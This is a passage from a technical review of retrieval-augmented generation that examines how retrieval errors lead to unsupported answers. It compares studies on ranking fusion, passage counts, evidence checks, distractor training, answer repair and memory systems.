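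Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, not unsupported content. Citation precision is a closer measure of support, but an agent can cite a relevant document for a claim that isn't in it.

The agents' confidence gives some indirect evidence. The prompt asked for a confidence percentage with each answer, and calibration error measures how far these percentages are from the agent's accuracy. It was 69% for GPT-4.1 with BM25, so the model must have been confident about many wrong answers. With the bi-encoder, it fell to 55% for GPT-4.1 and also fell for most other agents, but it rose from 13% to 17% for o3.

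BM25's poor results partly reflect its settings. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) tested an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-20b and found that constants suited to long documents raised BM25's recall by 76.8% and accuracy by 71.0%, relative to its earlier scores. In Chen and colleagues' test, the same model, at its highest reasoning setting, was 21.1% accurate with BM25 and 34.6% accurate with the bi-encoder, a gap that a 71% relative gain would close.

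Trained retrieval's lead may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table, but the link between recall and accuracy does not depend on the type of retriever. *CORE* (2026) changed how the agent searches and manages its context. With Qwen3.8-27B, evidence recall rose by 7.4 points and accuracy by 6.4 points over the stronger baseline.

### Three retrievers and two generators on legal questions

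Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, measured support directly with recent models. They wrote 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each based on one of 4,876 passages from a handbook for judges. They tested every combination of three embedding models and two generators. GPT-5.2 judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, regardless of whether those passages were the right ones. The last two columns show the share of answers that the retrieved passages did not support.

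| Embedding model | Labelled passage found | Unsupported, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unsupported, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 5% | 3% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 4% | 13% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 8% | 18% |

Butler and Butler conclude that performance depends mainly on retrieval, and their results for correct answers support this. Replacing OpenAI's embedding model with Kanon 2 raised the average share of correct answers by 17.5 percentage points. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

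The rate of unsupported answers depended on both the embedding model and the generator. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, the rate fell from 13% or 18% to 3% when the embedding model found the labelled passage more often. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was low regardless of the embedding model. The interaction between the two components was statistically significant (p = 0.017).

If a and b stayed the same, the formula linking recall to unsupported responses can be used to estimate b − a roughly. GPT-5.2's unsupported responses fell by 10 points when recall rose by 34 points, which implies a value of about 0.29. For Gemini, the same change of embedding model implies a value close to zero. Better retrieval gave Gemini more correct answers but hardly changed how often it went beyond its sources.

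The labels also understate how often the retrieved text was useful. With OpenAI's embedding model, Gemini gave 77 correct answers, at most four of which were unsupported, so at least 73 were both correct and supported. The search had found the labelled passage for only 52 questions, so other passages must have supported the correct answers to at least 21.

Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2 and paid for the benchmark. They disclose this and have released their data and code. Their interest calls for caution about Kanon 2's lead, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 and Gemini produced such different results from the same passages retrieved by the other two models. The choice of GPT-5.2 as judge does not explain the difference either, because any preference for its own answers would have made its rate look lower.

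The benchmark does not include BM25, and Butler and Butler deliberately wrote questions that share few words with the passages. The results therefore apply to differences between trained retrievers on questions where word matching would have done badly.

### Missing evidence or ignored evidence?

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that hallucination depends less on retrieval accuracy than on how the generator uses what it receives. They studied 3,000 HotpotQA questions and 1,500 medical questions in four steps:

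1. Split each question into facets, which are smaller questions about single facts.
2. Retrieve five text chunks for each facet with one bi-encoder.
3. Have the generator answer each facet three times: using only the chunks, with the option to decline; using the chunks and its own knowledge; and using its own knowledge alone.
4. Compare the three answers and assign the facet to a category.

The table gives the share of facets in each category, averaged over three generators.

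| Category | Researchers' description | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Search found nothing relevant | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Overridden | Generator ignored relevant evidence | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Misalignment | Chunks were on topic but did not support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Helpful | Evidence corrected the generator's own answer | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Robust | All three answers were correct | 19.0% | 13.6% |

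Overridden evidence appears to be four to seven times as common as missing evidence, but the failure category must reflect more than retrieval. On the medical questions, that category's share was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama 3 8B. All three models used the same retriever on the same facets, so the share of facets without relevant evidence should have been the same.

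The rule for "overridden" explains much of this. A facet counts as overridden if the retrieved chunks look relevant, the generator fails when restricted to them, and it succeeds when it may use its own knowledge. In the researchers' example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. One facet is whether Billy Vessels won the trophy. The best chunk had a similarity of 0.77, but the generator declined to answer when restricted to the chunks and answered correctly when it could use its own knowledge. Elchafei and colleagues classify this as overridden evidence, although they also describe the evidence as insufficient to fully support the answer.

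The generator may have been right to decline because the fact was missing, which Joren and colleagues define as insufficient context. Similarity to the question cannot show whether the fact was present, because a distractor also resembles the question.

The two studies would classify the same events differently. The table applies their definitions to four cases in which the retrieved text looks relevant.

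| What happened | Butler and Butler | Elchafei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing, correct answer from memory | Hallucination | Overridden |
| Fact missing, invented wrong answer | Hallucination | Misalignment |
| Fact missing, system declines | Retrieval error | Failure, or overridden if memory alone gives the answer |
| Fact present, but the generator uses it only when memory is also allowed | No error | Overridden |

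Neither study records a retrieval error in the first two cases, although both problems began with a missing fact. Butler and Butler can still detect the effect of retrieval because they changed the embedding model and GPT-5.2's hallucination rate changed with it. Elchafei and colleagues used a single retriever throughout, so their experiment cannot show how many errors a better retriever would have prevented.

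The category shares are not hallucination rates either, because "Overridden" includes correct answers from memory, some of which the retrieved text also supports. Dividing 42.3% by 5.8% therefore does not give the ratio of generator-caused to retriever-caused hallucinations.

Different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement, but the subjects and models also differ. Generators were trained on Wikipedia and can often answer HotpotQA questions without help, so they have more chances to rely on memory there than with a handbook on Victorian criminal law. Elchafei and colleagues also used older and smaller models than Butler and Butler.

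In Joren and colleagues' test, some answers were wrong even though the context was sufficient, which suggests that models sometimes ignore evidence. To find out how often this happens in the facet study, someone would have to label whether each set of chunks contains the answer and count overridden evidence only where it does.

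## Ways to limit the harm of a selection error

Every stage after the retriever depends on what it found, so the earliest remedy is to search in more than one way. Later remedies apply when the system decides whether to answer, while the generator writes, or after the text is finished. Most of these remedies take extra computing time, and some also reduce the number of correct answers.

### Merging a lexical and a learned ranking

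BM25 and a bi-encoder miss different items, so many systems run both and merge the results. Their scores are on different scales, which makes them hard to add up. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, avoid the problem by using only the ranks:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (c + r(d))

The sum runs over the ranked lists, and r(d) is the item's rank in each. The constant c is usually 60, though Mala and colleagues' hybrid search used a weighted version of this formula with a very small constant. If an item is missing from a list, *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) treats its rank there as infinite, so that list adds nothing to the item's score.

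Take the question of whether armadillos are from a Spanish-speaking country. Suppose each search returns five sentences and BM25 misses the useful one.

| Sentence | BM25 rank | Bi-encoder rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Armadillo" is a Spanish word | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 ≈ 0.0325 |
| The giant armadillo is the largest armadillo | 2 | 4 | 1/62 + 1/64 ≈ 0.0318 |
| Armadillos live in Mexico | missing | 1 | 1/61 ≈ 0.0164 |
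| Armadillos have leathery shells | 3 | missing | 1/63 ≈ 0.0159 |

The sentence about Mexico comes third, so a generator that reads three sentences receives it.

With c = 60, first place is worth only 1.6% more than second place, rather than twice as much as it would be with c = 0. A large constant stops one bad list from dominating, but it also gives less help to a good item that only one search finds. An item at rank 60 in both lists scores 2/120 ≈ 0.0167, slightly more than an item that one search ranks first and the other misses. If the lists are long and overlap heavily, dozens of mediocre items can push the good one out of the top five.

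Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, tested the fusion of BM25 and bi-encoder results on 23,088 questions about company filings that mix text and tables. Recall@5 was 0.644 for BM25 alone, 0.587 for the bi-encoder alone and 0.695 for the two combined. Reranking the top 50 fused results with a cross-encoder raised recall@5 to 0.816.

The fused top five still lacked the right document for 7,188 questions. In 29% of these cases, one of the two searches had ranked it in the top five, but fusion pushed it out. Lowering c from 60 to 10 raised recall@5 to 0.716, and averaging the two searches' scores instead of using ranks raised it to 0.726.

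The effect on answers was smaller. GPT-4.1-mini answered 25.1% of the questions correctly with BM25's documents, 28.2% with the fused ones and 35.0% with the right document. Fusion therefore achieved about a third of the gain possible from better retrieval. Akarsu and colleagues did not measure unsupported content, but a hybrid search had the lowest average hallucination rate in Mala and colleagues' comparison.

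Fusion can fail when one of the lists it combines is poor. In *Page-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for EvalLLM 2026* (2026), a study of search in French PDFs, the bi-encoder was weak and simple fusion did worse than BM25 alone. Reranking and splitting up the questions more than made up for the loss, but the system took longer to answer.

Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, found no clear benefit from another kind of fusion, which adds the search results for a machine-written paraphrase of each question. Their system at Dell already combined BM25 with embeddings. The right article was in the final ten results for about 51% of questions without the paraphrase and 44% to 48% with it, a drop that could be chance because the test had only 115 questions. When the reranker scored passages against the paraphrase instead of the original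 question, the right article came first for only 8% to 16% of questions, down from about 30%.

### How many items to pass on

Passing more items to the generator raises recall but also adds distractors. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, measured both effects by giving two Qwen3 models between zero and five passages. In one setup, the retriever searched a small pool of passages that was supplied with each question and usually contained the answer. In the other, it searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. "Rescued" is the share of questions for which five passages turned a wrong answer into a right one, and "spoiled" is the share for which they turned a right answer into a wrong one.

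| Model and source | No passages | 1 | 3 | 5 | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, small pool | 54.1% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 57.0% | 60.6% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is the change in accuracy. With good retrieval, most of the gain came from the first passage. With poor retrieval, the first passage lowered accuracy the most, and further passages recovered some of the loss, probably because they sometimes contained the fact missing from the first.

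A system could choose the number of passages separately for each question. Dong and colleagues first had the model answer without passages, then used its confidence in that answer to decide how many to retrieve. Confidence was useful for deciding whether to retrieve at all. Using it raised the 8B model's accuracy on Wikipedia by 5.1 percentage points, with an average of at most two passages per question. But confidence was barely better than chance for choosing between one passage and five, and with the small pools, always reading two or three passages worked at least as well. Generating the trial answer also took almost as long as answering with one passage.

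This method has another drawback for reducing hallucination, because it can increase unsupported content even as it improves accuracy. When the model is confident, the system skips retrieval, so no selected item supports the answer.

Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to predict how many facts each question needed and pass on that many passages. On Musique, this did worse than always passing on five. Even with perfect predictions, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) was 0.200, against 0.221 for five passages. The needed passages were often further down the list, so a shorter list left them out. The prediction helped only after a language model had picked the passages from a longer list, which raised F1 from 0.260 to 0.283 with the best retriever.

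Iratni and colleagues also showed an advantage of keeping the list short. Adding one distractor to complete evidence lowered answer quality by more than 26% for questions that needed two facts and by about 14% for those that needed three or four. Their generator, Flan-T5-XL, is much weaker than current models.

Other methods use the search results or past questions to decide how many passages to keep. According to *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), some systems cut the list where the similarity scores drop sharply, which works badly when relevant and irrelevant passages have similar scores. *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (2026) groups similar questions in advance and sets a number for each group. It reports a 36.64% improvement in F1 in a live test. Dong and colleagues warn that researchers usually compare adaptive methods with a large fixed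 number of passages, when a smaller fixed number might do just as well.

The best number of passages also depends on the generator. In *AuthTrace* (2026), going from 5 to 15 passages lowered the share of useful passages but increased the number of correct answers. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026), which used a small local model, faithfulness fell once the model received more than 10 passages. Shuster and colleagues' 2021 system made more factual errors with 25 passages than with 5.

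### Checking the evidence before answering

A language model can judge each retrieved document before it reaches the generator. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a single relevance judgment per document raised the proportion of useful documents in the selection from less than half to about 75% when the distractors came from other questions. Distractors that stated a plausible wrong answer were harder to filter out. Averaging three quality judgments gave no reliable gain over one.

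If no passage is good enough, the system can search again or decline to answer. Akarsu and colleagues tested a version of the first option, called corrective RAG:

1. Retrieve five documents with the fused search.
2. Have GPT-4.1-mini label each one relevant, ambiguous or irrelevant.
3. If none is relevant, rewrite the question and search again.
4. Keep the better of the two sets of results.

The model rejected all five documents for 14,569 questions, or 63%. But the fused search had missed the right document for only 7,188 questions, so for at least 7,381 the rejected documents must have included the right one. Final recall@5 was 0.658, lower than the 0.695 of the first search, which this step was meant to correct. The new queries, or the choice between the two sets of results, must have lost documents that the first search had found.

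If the system had declined to answer instead of searching again, it would have refused all of those 7,381 questions despite having the right document. A check can also block correct answers that the generator would have given from memory. Suppose a system gives 80 answers, and a check correctly classifies 90% of cases with sufficient evidence and 90% of cases without it.

| Answers without the check | Number | Withheld by the check |
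|---|---|---|
| Correct, with sufficient evidence | 60 | 6 |
| Correct, from memory | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong, without sufficient evidence | 10 | 9 |

The check withholds 15 correct answers to prevent nine wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times (15/9) as much harm as a correct answer does good. A law firm might accept that trade, but a trivia app probably would not. If every statement needs a source, correct answers from memory have no value, so the check loses only six useful ones. The even split between right and wrong answers without evidence is realistic for the leading models in Joren and colleagues' tests.

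### Searching repeatedly

Some questions need a second search whose query depends on what the first one finds. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the top ten passages held all the labelled evidence for only 19% of 2,255 questions that require combining several facts. An agent can find the first fact and use it to search for the next.

Letting a model read more paragraphs usually helps, but not always. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a model could request up to two more paragraphs for each of 6,000 questions. The average share of needed paragraphs it had read rose from 83.6% to 91.1%, and F1 rose from 66.9 to 69.3. After the extra reading, 211 more answers were exactly right, but 83 that had been exactly right no longer were.

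Long chains of look-ups are still difficult for current models. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all the questions that needed two linked look-ups but only 66.7% of those that needed five. Small losses at each step could explain much of this drop. If each look-up succeeded 92% of the time, five in a row would succeed about 66% of the time.

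In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), adding distractors (irrelevant records) led a DeepSeek agent to make 1.65 more information requests per case on average. The study does not establish that these requests gave the agent better evidence.

An early mistake can also misdirect later searches. Suppose a user asks where the director of *Jaws* was born, and the agent wrongly concludes from its first search that George Lucas directed the film. It then searches for Lucas's birthplace, finds a reliable page that gives Modesto, California, and answers "Modesto". The correct answer is Cincinnati, where Steven Spielberg, the film's director, was born. Checking the final answer against the second page would not catch the error, because Lucas was born in Modesto.

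Mishra and colleagues describe the mechanism in general terms. After each reasoning step, the agent's working memory becomes

M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {c_t}

where c_t is the new conclusion. The agent writes its next query from this memory, which holds its own conclusions alongside the retrieved text. A false conclusion can therefore shape every later query, and the results may appear to confirm it. Repeated rewriting can also move the query away from the user's original question. Mishra and colleagues do not measure how often either problem occurs.

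The agent could catch the *Jaws* error by checking the claim about Lucas against the first results before searching again. This adds a model call at every step. A limit on the number of searches, such as the retrieval budget in *AB-RAG* (2026), keeps computation down but does not remove a false conclusion from the agent's memory.

### Training the generator on bad selections

A developer can also train the generator on the kinds of mistakes the selector makes. The model learns to give the correct answer when a training example contains the evidence along with several distractors, and to decline when it contains only distractors. Using the correct answer as the target in the second case would teach the model to state facts that its passages do not contain. Dialogue models learned a similar habit from the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia.

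Amiraz and colleagues describe two earlier versions of this method. Yoran and colleagues (2024) took distractors from search results and included examples with deliberately irrelevant passages. Abdumalikov and colleagues (2024) generated passages that contained the question but not the answer, or the answer but not the question, to teach a model when to decline to answer.

Ordinary search does not always return a misleading passage, so Amiraz and colleagues also searched with a modified query vector:

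E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λ × E_D(a)

Here E_Q(q) is the vector of the question, E_D(a) is the vector of the correct answer, and λ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer. For the question about Abraham Lincoln's birth, the search favours passages about Lincoln that do not give the date. The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors, such as passages that mention a wrong answer but state that it is wrong.

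Models trained on these distractors were up to 7.5% more accurate than models trained on conventional data. That figure does not show how often the models declined to answer when the evidence was missing. Training a model to decline can fail. Joren and colleagues' Mistral model declined less often on Musique after such training. Better retrievers also return more misleading distractors, so a developer who replaces the selector may have to retrain the generator.

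*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) trains the selector rather than the generator, using the quality of the generator's answers as the training signal. When no passage closely matches the question, the selector sends the generator more passages, even though this adds distractors. Because the generator is unchanged, the method can work with a commercial model that the developer cannot retrain.

### Repairing the finished answer

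A system can also look for unsupported statements after the text is generated. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways to repair them, using RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the unsupported parts. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, and the researchers split those answers into 7,926 claims. A language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The researchers sent claims with a probability below 0.5 to be repaired.

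One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison sentence but not the arrest date.

- Removal deleted the whole claim.
- Extraction replaced it with the source's own sentence, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
- Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

The system checked each replacement and rejected any that still lacked support. It substituted an extract for a rejected rewrite if possible, and otherwise deleted the claim. Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained a hallucination.

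| Repair | Text kept | Hallucinated, Qwen | Hallucinated, Llama | Hallucinated, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Removal | 64% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Extraction | 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with removal leaving the fewest hallucinations and the least text. The sizes of the reductions are much less certain, because before any repair the judges flagged hallucinations in 74% to 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean. The reductions were largest with Qwen as the judge, perhaps partly because a Qwen model had also chosen which claims to repair.

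The repairs also changed many statements that needed no change. Among claims that could be matched to the human annotations, the checking model caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but 60% of the claims it flagged were not marked as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers it received. The detector had also missed 203 faulty answers, so these were never repaired.

The amount of text kept also doesn't show whether an answer is still useful. In a restaurant description, extraction replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a source sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement counts as kept text even though it doesn't describe the ambience. Nobody has yet asked readers which repaired answers they prefer.

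### When the selected text is wrong

These checks compare the answer only with the selected items, so an answer that is faithful to a wrong or outdated item, such as the old page with Apple's former address, will pass even a perfect check.

Repair can introduce an error that the generator had avoided. Suppose the selector returns a page written before Apple moved its headquarters, but the generator correctly answers "Apple Park" based on its training. The check finds no support for this answer in the page, so extraction replaces it with the old address, which is false even though the page fully supports it.

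Catching a selection error requires evidence beyond the selected items. Mishra and colleagues describe systems that run a new search for each claim in a draft, which roughly doubles the response time. The retriever's recall limits this check, and a similar query to the same retriever may well return the same outdated page. A different retriever, or a rule that prefers recent pages, is more likely to find the new one.

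Assistants with long-term memory have a related problem because some of the sources they select from are notes they wrote during earlier conversations. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with three notes: ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, a friend of the user took it for a headache and felt better, and the assistant should recommend common painkillers for headaches. If the user has a headache and asks about ibuprofen, the second and third notes, though real, may outrank the warning and support a dangerous recommendation.

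To find where such errors begin, Ha and colleagues classified 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems, using conversations from a benchmark called LoCoMo. They looked for the correct answer in three places:

1. If the retrieved notes contained it, the error came either from reasoning or from poor retrieval, such as a misleading note ranked above the right one.
2. If it was in storage but not among the retrieved notes, the error came from retrieval.
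3. If it was only in the original conversation, the error came from writing the notes.

When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of the errors arose at retrieval. These include cases in which the system retrieved the right note along with misleading ones, so better recall alone would not prevent them all. When the conversation did not contain the answer and the assistant should have declined, 97.7% of the errors began when the system stored an unsupported note. GPT-5.2 did the detailed labelling, and people agreed with 93% of its labels.

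Ha and colleagues' system, MemGuard, stores notes about facts, events and rules separately and decides how many of each type a question needs. On questions that could not be answered from the conversation, it scored 89.5%, compared with 68.8% for an earlier system, A-Mem, using the same language model. But MemGuard took an average of 17.8 seconds to store ten notes, compared with about 0.2 seconds for MemOS. Retrieving more notes raised MemGuard's average accuracy but made it more likely to answer questions it should have declined.
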